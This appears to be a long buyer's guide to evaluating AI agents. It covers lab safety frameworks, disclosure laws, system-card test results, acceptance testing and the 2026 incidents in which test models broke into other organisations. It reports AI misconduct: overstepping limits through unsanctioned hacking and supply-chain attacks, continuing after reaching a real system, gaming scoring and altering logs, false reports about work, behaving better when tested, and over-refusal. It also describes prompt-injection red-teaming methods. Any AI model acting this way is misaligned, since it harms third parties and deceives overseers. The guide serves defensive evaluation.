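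At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to release a model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. In other cases, the board could still stop a release by replacing the chief executive, but that would be a drastic step.

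OpenAI's framework gives the board's Safety and Security Committee "oversight" without defining the committee's powers. They are clearer in the statement of no objection that Delaware's attorney general issued when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The statement's terms let the committee halt a release even if the model is within the framework's thresholds. This is the strongest written power to stop a release that a buyer will find at any of the three labs. It works only if the committee hears about problems in time, so a buyer with access to OpenAI's staff could ask whether the committee sees test results before a release and whether it has ever delayed one.

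An outsider can't tell from Google DeepMind's phrase "the appropriate governance function" whose decision it is. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the governance section Google added in April as thin and finds little external accountability.

The people who hold these roles can also change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A buyer can ask who leads the team now.

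**Internal use.** The Hugging Face break-in is one reason for buyers to care about models they will never use. Another is that a lab's internal agents may be able to reach systems that hold customers' data. Before OpenAI widely uses a model with High cyber abilities inside the company, it requires protections against the model misbehaving. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, welcomes the attention to internal use but criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

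Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model to outsiders. For models that could speed up AI research, its requirements also cover high-risk internal use. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly.

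**Outside review.** A buyer should separate what a lab must do from what it may do. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust can ask for a review at other times. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. OpenAI commits to outside testing if it decides that a model needs deeper study and if a suitable tester is available. Under any of these policies, a lab could release the model used in a buyer's agent without an outsider reviewing the decision.

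### What the law makes labs publish

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new model above that computing threshold, they must also publish a report that covers its intended uses and restrictions, summarizes their catastrophic risk assessments and describes any role outsiders played in those assessments. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

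For a buyer, the most useful part of the law is the duty to follow the framework, because it is illegal for a lab to mislead the public about its compliance. But the lab can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons.

A lab's legally relevant commitments may also be outside its best-known safety document. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code. A buyer looking for commitments that a regulator might enforce should read these compliance documents too.

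New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

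The EU AI Act gives more help to companies that build on someone else's model. Article 53 requires labs to give them documentation that explains the model's capabilities and limits. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use rules, maximum input and output sizes, integration requirements, and information about the training data. Developers of free, open-source models must provide this documentation only if the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk".

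The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for labs to show that they meet their legal duties. Labs that sign its transparency chapter, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have, must publish a contact for requests and normally supply necessary further information within 14 days. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

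HubSpot, for example, could request this documentation from OpenAI for its Breeze agents. A customer that only configures a Breeze agent probably could not, but it can ask whether HubSpot has the documentation and which of the limits described there affect the agent. A buyer that builds its own agent directly on a lab's model may be entitled to the documentation. If a vendor that sells in the EU has never looked at it, that is a reason to question the vendor's diligence, even if the lab's practices are sound.

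### Promises to pause, and what the labs did

In 2023, Anthropic committed in its first policy to pause development if a model was about to become more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, but the company dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

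Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful lab stops while others continue, it says, the least careful labs set the pace, and the careful lab can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic now commits to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met.

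The argument is coherent, and a lab that no longer intends to keep a promise should withdraw it openly. But customers have lost a commitment that depended only on Anthropic, and its replacement depends largely on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

OpenAI has loosened its position too. According to Fortune (2025), it used to say that it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". It can now release a model it rates High if it judges the safeguards sufficient. It can also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them, provided that it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind also considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models. A rival's careless release could therefore give any of the three labs a reason to accept weaker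 protection on the model a buyer uses.

The labs' recent conduct is more encouraging than these changes suggest. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one type of training for two weeks on models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run of that type on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. These steps are expensive, and the framework's Critical threshold was one reason for them.

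OpenAI also disclosed in the announcement that it had not been monitoring all of the training and other work in which its models used tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the chief scientist's account that the model that escaped was not monitored because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level, but it had not updated it by August 18, when it already suspected that Astra had reached that level.

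On November 18, 2026, a group of prominent figures signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited its February decision on pauses. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported that week that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

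Anthropic's general answer to the charge of racing, already in its policy, is that stopping alone could make the world less safe. Twelve days after the statement, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The timing does not prove that the critics caused it. Amodei (2026) also set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

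The statement concerns the company's strategy, so it gives a buyer only weak evidence about how well Claude processes claims. The pause affects buyers more directly because it could delay the next Claude model. A buyer whose plans depend on that model should ask the vendor what happens if it arrives months late.

### When employees object

Boards get most of their information from the executives they supervise, so employees need a direct way to reach the board. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. The board receives a quarterly update on these reports, and any complaint about the officer must go to at least one director. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.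 OpenAI's framework refers employees to its Raising Concerns Policy and commits the company to investigating potential violations.

SB 53 bars labs from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large labs must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

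A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether such protections work. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. The Associated Press gave both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

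A buyer cannot settle who is right. Labs have legitimate secrets, including their customers' data, and must be able to enforce rules about them. But SB 53 does not list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients to whom staff can make protected disclosures, so staff who speak to one depend mainly on the lab's own rules. A large customer could ask OpenAI or any other lab for its written rules on what staff may tell an outside evaluator.

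### Catastrophic risks and ordinary losses

OpenAI's framework addresses "severe harm", which it defines as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. At $15,000 a day, the insurer's deductible error would take about 180 years to reach $1 billion.

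Some of the work on severe risks also helps ordinary customers. Since the July break-in, OpenAI has been training its most capable models to be more honest about their actions and less inclined to exploit weaknesses in the tools they use. An agent that reports a refund it never issued has a similar but less serious fault. Other safeguards might hinder these customers, such as a filter for questions about chemical weapons that blocks a claim for a chemical spill.

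A lab's governance probably reveals more about its candour than about the reliability of its models. In 2024 Anthropic published a list of its own failures to follow its policy, including evaluations finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes. Such admissions are welcome, but a lab risks little by making them. OpenAI disclosed the gap in its monitoring after the break-in had become public.

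Decisions that cost a lab money, such as OpenAI's delayed training run and Anthropic's paused releases, are better evidence. But both companies also benefit from looking careful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

There is little evidence on whether labs with better governance have fewer ordinary failures, so buyers should give governance modest weight. A buyer can reasonably use it to choose between two agents that performed equally well in the buyer's own tests. If a lab publishes no framework, or removes a safeguard without explaining why, the buyer has less reason to expect a prompt warning about a flaw and should require human approval for anything the agent cannot undo. The insurer needs only one afternoon for the framework and should spend the rest of the week on test invoices.

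## Checking how the agent itself was tested

A lab can follow its safety framework fully and still supply a model that obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice. A buyer can judge that risk by reading what the lab and the vendor have published about their tests, looking for tests by outsiders, and running its own. Little evidence has been published for most agents. Even the better reports need careful reading, because two tests of the same model can give failure rates as different as zero and more than 50%.

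### What the AI Agent Index found

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers disclose about 30 agents, but did not test how the agents behave. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, such as who makes it, which tools it can use and whether the user can stop it. They used only information that was public by December 31, 2025, and gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries.

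Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, lists them: guardrails, isolation from other systems, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, outside testing, benchmarks, rewards for people who report flaws, and known incidents. Across 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Products for businesses had the largest share of empty safety entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

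The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card that covered the agent itself and not just its underlying model: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The ChatGPT agent card describes a product that is no longer on sale.

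A filled entry may not contain much either. HubSpot discloses that its Breeze agents use a protective filter called PurpleLlama and that the security firm PacketLabs has tried to break into the product, but it does not publish the firm's methods or results. A buyer could ask to see PacketLabs' report under a confidentiality agreement, and should check whether the firm tried to mislead the agent or only to get past the software's logins.

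The index has limits that matter to a buyer. An empty entry means the researchers found nothing public, so the company may have run tests and kept the results private. They looked for facts about the agent itself, so an agent built on a thoroughly tested model can still have a nearly empty record. They read documents in English and Mandarin only, and left out specialised products such as legal agents. Only four developers sent substantive comments.

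The researchers have also corrected their figures. The Cambridge press release listed 198 empty entries out of 1,350 and five agents with known security incidents or concerns. The current version of the paper has 227 empty entries and eight such agents. The latest edition on the AI Agent Index website is the "Updated 2025 Edition". After a year of new releases, a buyer should use the index as a list of things to look for and get the answers from the vendor's current documents.

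### Finding the right system card

The buyer first has to match the system card to the model its agent runs on. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for GPT-6 Cyber, an October update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and an addendum that covers GPT-6.1 Terra. If a vendor says only that its agent "uses GPT-6", the buyer can't tell which of these to read. OpenAI published the newer *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

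Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A test result for Mythos in those fields may therefore not apply to an agent that runs on Fable.

Cards also change after publication. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, and two days later corrected several charts that had used the name "Mythos" instead of "Fable". OpenAI added results on prompt injection to its GPT-5.6 card after releasing it, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The buyer should save a dated copy of any card it relies on.

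Most of a long system card is irrelevant to an office agent. The useful parts describe tests in which the lab gave the model tools and checked what it did with them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of such tests in unusual detail. VentureBeat reported the main prompt injection figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and Digital Applied (2026) did the same for Claude Fable 5.

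| Topic | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.21% of attacks succeeded in OpenAI's own test; 8.5% of attackers' goals within 15 attempts in an outside one | Opus 4.6: 0% in a coding test, 57.1% by the 200th attempt on a graphical interface with safeguards on. Fable 5: 0.41% in a coding test |
| Unauthorised or hidden actions | Unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of deliberately difficult office tasks, with the standard rules on asking for approval | Fable 5: no sabotage escaped a monitor that read the model's reasoning; 9.2% did when the model stopped writing its reasoning out |
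| False reports about its own work | About a quarter of the rate of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in coding tasks chosen to provoke them | Fable 5: 4.6% of code summaries were dishonest, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6 |

Buyers cannot use these figures to tell which lab's model is safer, because the tests within each row are all different. The figures are more useful for comparing a model with its predecessor. Google's agent card in the index covers Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which dates from 2025. A buyer whose agent runs on a later Gemini model should ask the vendor for that model's card and look for results on the same three topics.

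A newer model isn't always better in the ways that matter to a buyer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more legitimate requests in some coding tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of OpenAI's November card, quotes the company's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of agent behaviour but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. In that respect, the new models are worse for a finance team that reads only the agent's closing message.

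### Why the figures differ so much

Attackers who tried to mislead Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface by clicking and typing, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the figure had risen to 78.6%, and Anthropic's safeguards lowered it only to 57.1%. A vendor selling an agent that fills in web forms could truthfully quote the coding result, even though the graphical interface result is closer to how the agent would be used.

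The tools probably matter because they determine what the model has to read and what it can do afterwards. A web page can contain advertisements, comments and invisible text, any of which might hold an instruction. A restricted coding task has fewer places to hide one. The buyer should therefore look for the test whose tools most resemble its own agent's and ignore the average.

Test results can depend on whether safeguards were on. To learn how the model itself behaves, a lab turns off the filters around it, so the result may look worse than the product's would. OpenAI did this in several of its Astra tests, but the outside test in the table used a version with safeguards enabled. In that test, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, ran 1,810 selected attacks against Astra. The attacks' estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for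 GPT-5.6 Sol.

An agent's instructions are also a safeguard. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of rules about when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases without the policy and 7.4% with it. Astra's rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. Astra leaked data in between 4% and 5% of cases with or without the policy. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke failures, so ordinary work should produce far fewer. The policy is the default in OpenAI's own products, but a vendor that builds on the model may have written different rules. The buyer should ask for those rules before relying on the lower figures.

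A buyer should also find out where the attacks came from, because a model is likely to do well on attacks it has trained on. In its system card for GPT-5.2, the model that ServiceNow offers its customers, OpenAI said it took its prompt injection tests from the same data it used for training. It acknowledged that the results therefore don't show how the model would cope with new attacks.

A "success rate" can mean two things. In the Fable 5 test, attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario, and the 0.41% success rate could be the share of attempts that worked or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. The first would be much more worrying, because one success in 200 attempts is enough for a scenario to count as broken. A buyer who sees such a figure in a sales presentation should check how the card defines it.

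### Tests by government institutes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some models before their release and has less reason than a lab to make them look good. In September 2026, it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. The testers asked Astra to complete a cybersecurity exercise and watched for attacks on targets outside the exercise. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. The testers also turned off the filters that normally block such activity.

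In 29.2% of UK AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects, which other software would then have used (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI found that Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did.

OpenAI's own card gives a different impression. The company hid forbidden shortcuts in some of its hardest hacking exercises, and Sol seriously tried to exploit them 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's test covered only two planted services and AISI gave the model other ways to overstep. OpenAI warns that its result is limited evidence about anything beyond those services. A model that has stopped breaking one kind of rule may still break others, which is a good reason to look for more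 than one tester.

The 29.2% figure is of little concern to a delivery company whose agent can only look up parcels. It matters more to a buyer whose coding agent can publish software or open accounts, and that buyer should require a person to approve each use of either permission. Even that buyer should not treat the figure as a forecast. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate study of how well the models can break into a company network, AISI notes that results with safeguards disabled do not reflect performance in public deployment.

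Both studies compare OpenAI's models only with one another, so a buyer can't use them to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan's tests are more useful for this because both labs report results from them. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. To compare that result with Astra's 8.5%, a buyer would need to confirm that both labs used the same attacks, the same number of attempts and comparable safeguards.

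### What a 1% success rate means over 100 attempts

A vendor might report that hidden instructions mislead its agent only 1% of the time. An attacker who can send one email can usually send 100. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the next, as with rolls of a die. Real attacks aren't independent, so calculations that assume they are can overstate or understate attackers' success. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, independent attempts with a 17.8% chance each would have brought the attackers' success rate to 79% after eight tries, but it was only 78.6% after 200. Some scenarios were probably easy to break and others very hard, so attackers succeeded early in the easy ones and kept failing in the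 rest.

Attempts can also lack independence in ways that help the attacker. A criminal who sees why one message failed can rewrite it, and wording that works once may work on every customer of the same vendor. An average attack success rate of 1% may also include one type of task on which the agent always fails, and an attacker who finds that task needs only one attempt.

The 63% shows why a small percentage can matter over many attempts, but it is not a prediction. The buyer can easily reduce the number of attempts by limiting how many messages from an unknown sender the agent will process in a day and having an employee check any sender who reaches the limit.

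### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose an agent completes 300 test tasks without an error. An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of tasks would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049. The buyer can therefore rule out error rates above roughly 1% with the usual 95% confidence, but not lower ones. If the agent will handle 20,000 tasks a month, it could still make about 200 errors a month.

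The true number may be much smaller, but the buyer would need more trials to find out. When an agent makes no errors in testing, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on its error rate. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, or 20 errors a month, the agent would have to complete about 3,000 tasks without a mistake.

The calculation assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the real ones. Running one task 300 times shows little beyond how consistently the agent does that task. A set of examples chosen by the vendor has the same weakness, however large it is.

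### The buyer's own acceptance test

A good system card can help buyers rule out a poor model, but only buyers can test the agent with their own data, tools and permissions. One example is the agent that refunds customers for parcels more than five days late, now at a company that receives 20,000 complaints a month.

The company tests the agent on real complaints drawn at random from the past three months. Two employees decide the right outcome for each before they see the agent's answer, because people tend to accept a plausible answer once they have read it. To find weaknesses, the company also collects a few dozen awkward cases, such as two customers with the same name or a parcel with no recorded delivery date. It should score these separately, because including them in the random sample would distort the error rate.

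The test should use the exact product, model version, instructions, tools and approval rules that the company plans to use, connected to a copy of the order database and a payment system that moves no money. If the vendor turns on an extra filter for the trial, the company should either keep it afterwards or repeat the test without it. Someone should record the model version and the date, since passing doesn't show that a later model would also pass.

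To test how the agent handles hostile content, the testers hide instructions wherever a stranger could put them, such as the text of a complaint, a photo of a damaged box or the file name of an attachment. Each instruction should ask for something forbidden but harmless in the test, such as a refund to a dummy account or a message containing an invented customer's address, sent to a mailbox the company controls. The testers might get 20 attempts at each route and should rewrite the instruction after every failure, as a criminal would. They then check the dummy account and the mailbox rather than rely on the agent's description of what it did. The company needs the vendor's written permission first, because an unannounced attack could breach the contract or trigger a ban.

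The testers should examine how the agent reached its answer as well as the answer itself. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent safety, recommends measuring rule violations and the completeness of the agent's records alongside task success. For example, an agent might issue the correct refund after opening the files of ten unrelated customers. It would pass a test that checked only the refund, even though the same privacy breach could recur thousands of times a month.

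Testers can learn a lot in a few minutes by disconnecting the order database and asking the agent to settle a complaint. The agent should reply that it can't check the order. OpenAI ran a similar test in which its models got a question that required a search but had no working search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. An agent that invents a delivery date in the database test should not issue refunds by itself, whatever its score on the other tasks.

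The company should write down what counts as a pass before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise, a manager who has already promised the agent to the board may excuse each failure. The company should set separate pass marks for ordinary mistakes and forbidden actions.

For ordinary mistakes, the company might tolerate an error rate of 2%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, it can accept at most one error in 300 tasks. Even an agent with a true error rate of 1% would fail this test about four times in five. With 1,000 tasks, the company can accept 12 errors, and the same agent would pass about 79% of the time. But at five minutes a task, checking 1,000 answers takes 83 hours of staff time, compared with 25 hours for 300. A company that can't spare the time could start with 300 tasks and add more only if the agent makes a handful of errors.

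The acceptable failure rate for forbidden actions should be zero. If one planted instruction produces a refund, the attack is possible, and the exact percentage hardly matters. The company should also decide in advance what it will do if the agent fails. The agent might still draft replies while an employee approves every refund, or it might handle only messages that customers submit through a form with no free text. If neither arrangement saves enough work to justify the price, the company should not buy the agent.

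The testers should also count how often the agent refuses a legitimate complaint or asks for approval it doesn't need. An agent that refers half of its cases to an employee may pass all the safety tests without saving any time.

Finally, a model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. OpenAI saw more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz expects this to make test results more misleading over time. The company can make its test less obvious by using realistic names, amounts and spelling mistakes instead of "Test Customer 1". It can then run the agent on live complaints for a few weeks while employees make the final decisions, and apply the same pass mark to the decisions the agent would have made.

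## Reading a lab's incident disclosures

A company that tests an agent on 1,000 complaints will probably miss a fault that appears once in 20,000 tasks. Labs run their models far more often than any one customer does, so they may find such faults first. A buyer can learn about some of these faults from incident disclosures, and can also work out how long the lab took to notice them.

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were testing reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. The three labs disclosed these incidents between July 21 and August 5, so a buyer can compare how they handled similar problems.

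### Six points to check

- **Who detected the event.** If the lab found it, its monitoring works at least some of the time. If a victim, a contractor or a journalist found it, the lab might otherwise never have known.
- **Days to detection.** The buyer should count from the event itself, because a lab will naturally emphasise how fast it acted once it knew.
- **Days to notify those harmed.** Victims who don't know about a break-in can't change their passwords or look for damage.
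- **Days to publication.** Other customers may need the warning too, although a short delay is reasonable while a victim repairs its systems.
- **What the lab left out.** Common gaps include the date of the event, the name of the model and the effect on the victim.
- **Whether anyone independent checked the account.** It matters who set the limits of the review and which records the reviewers saw.

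The dates for OpenAI below come from its August 26 technical report, and those for Anthropic come from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta's first statement, which it gave to journalists, contained much less information.

| Point | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detected it | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in; OpenAI later traced it to its own models | Anthropic, in a review it began after OpenAI's disclosure | Irregular, a company that tests models for Meta |
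| Event to detection | 7 to 9 days (July 11–13 to July 20) | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest case (April to July 24) | Unknown; the statement gave no date for the event |
| Detection to telling victims | Same day, but Hugging Face already knew of the break-in | 3 days (July 27); one of the three victims had not been reachable by July 30 | Unknown |
| Detection to publication | 1 day (July 21); full report after 37 days | 6 days (July 30) | Unknown; Meta confirmed the incident on August 5 |
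| Left out | The prompt given to the agents | The victims' names and most of the transcripts | The dates and the effect on the victim |
| Independent check | METR and Redwood Research, for July 7–13 only | A METR review, still under discussion on July 30 | None mentioned |

### What the dates show

OpenAI published its first account quickly, a day after it understood what had happened, but it had needed help to work that out. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked the company whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reports that an internal alert on July 19 then led OpenAI to its own agents.

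The figure of seven to nine days also understates how long OpenAI took to recognise how serious the problem was, because its staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a security test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service, and they shut it down. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet the next day. Counting from May 26, the delay was 55 days.

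OpenAI disclosed all of this itself and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The alarms worked several times, but the people who received them did not see how the events were connected. A buyer with access to a lab's staff could therefore ask what the monitoring covers and who has the authority to stop a test when an alert arrives at night.

Anthropic's record is almost the reverse. It began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic stresses that its review was proactive, and no victim had complained, but it began searching only after learning from a competitor's accident what to look for. It acknowledges that monitoring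 the tests as they ran would have helped it find the problem sooner.

Meta's case is the hardest to judge. The Information reported it first, and CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* dates Meta's confirmation to August 5. According to Maundrill's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (2026), Meta said it had learned of the incident from Irregular and promised a "full retrospective". Meta did not mention what had happened to the victim, but Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems.

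Two days after Meta's confirmation, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked the company for a timeline with exact times, including when it detected the activity and when it notified those affected. Meta had until September 7 to reply. Ball (2026) complains in the headline of the September 16 issue of the newsletter *This Week In AI Docs* that Meta's retrospective included only fifteen words about the website its model had breached. A buyer considering an agent that runs on a Meta model should look in the retrospective for the dates missing from the table, and ask Meta for any that aren't there.

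Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all used the same tester, Irregular. Errors in how Irregular set up its tests gave Anthropic's and Meta's models access to the internet. On August 4, OpenAI reported a similar error in one of Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models, in addition to the Hugging Face case. A buyer who switched between these labs because of the incidents would still have depended on a lab that used Irregular. Irregular has since said that it has no open issues and is writing a paper on how to run such tests safely, according to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*.

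### What outside reviewers add

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The two groups had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and they published 91 pages, compared with OpenAI's 37. Their work covers the attack well, but OpenAI is the only source for the account of the warnings in May and June. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but a buyer should give more weight to reviewers who publish their own report.

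In their outside review of the attack, METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many press accounts had described them as trying to steal the answers to a test. Forlini reports that the agents also put considerable effort into altering the records of their own actions. Any buyer can act on that finding by storing an agent's logs where the agent has no permission to change them.

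Anthropic published its July post while it was still discussing a review with METR, so the post is the company's own account. Labs have recently begun giving some evaluators employee-like access through embedded assessments, which may make such reviews quicker to arrange.

Until an outsider has checked a disclosure, a buyer should separate the events it describes from the lab's interpretation of them. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. Anthropic has a good argument for this view, since it had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But in the same post, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's system, and carried on. A buyer whose agent runs on Opus 4.7 should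 give more weight to that behaviour than to Anthropic's interpretation.

### What incidents in testing tell a customer

*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) points out that none of these incidents took place in a customer's deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic had also turned off some of the safeguards that protect their public products. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data, and Anthropic says its test systems have no access to customer data. A delivery company has little reason to fear that its refund agent will attack a third party's servers.

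The incidents are more informative about monitoring. Katie Moussouris, whose company helps others manage software flaws, told Fortune she was "taken aback" by how long the labs took to detect the behaviour. Labs have strong reasons to watch a test of hacking ability closely. If a lab can miss a break-in for three months, a customer should not expect it to notice an agent paying claims incorrectly. In most cases the lab couldn't tell anyway, because it doesn't know the customer's rules.

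Zero data retention makes this more pressing. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing stored transcripts. Without them, a lab will have little to review when someone discovers a fault months later. The added privacy is often worth that loss, but the customer then needs to keep its own records of what the agent read and did. An insurer, for example, might keep them for as long as it can reopen a claim.

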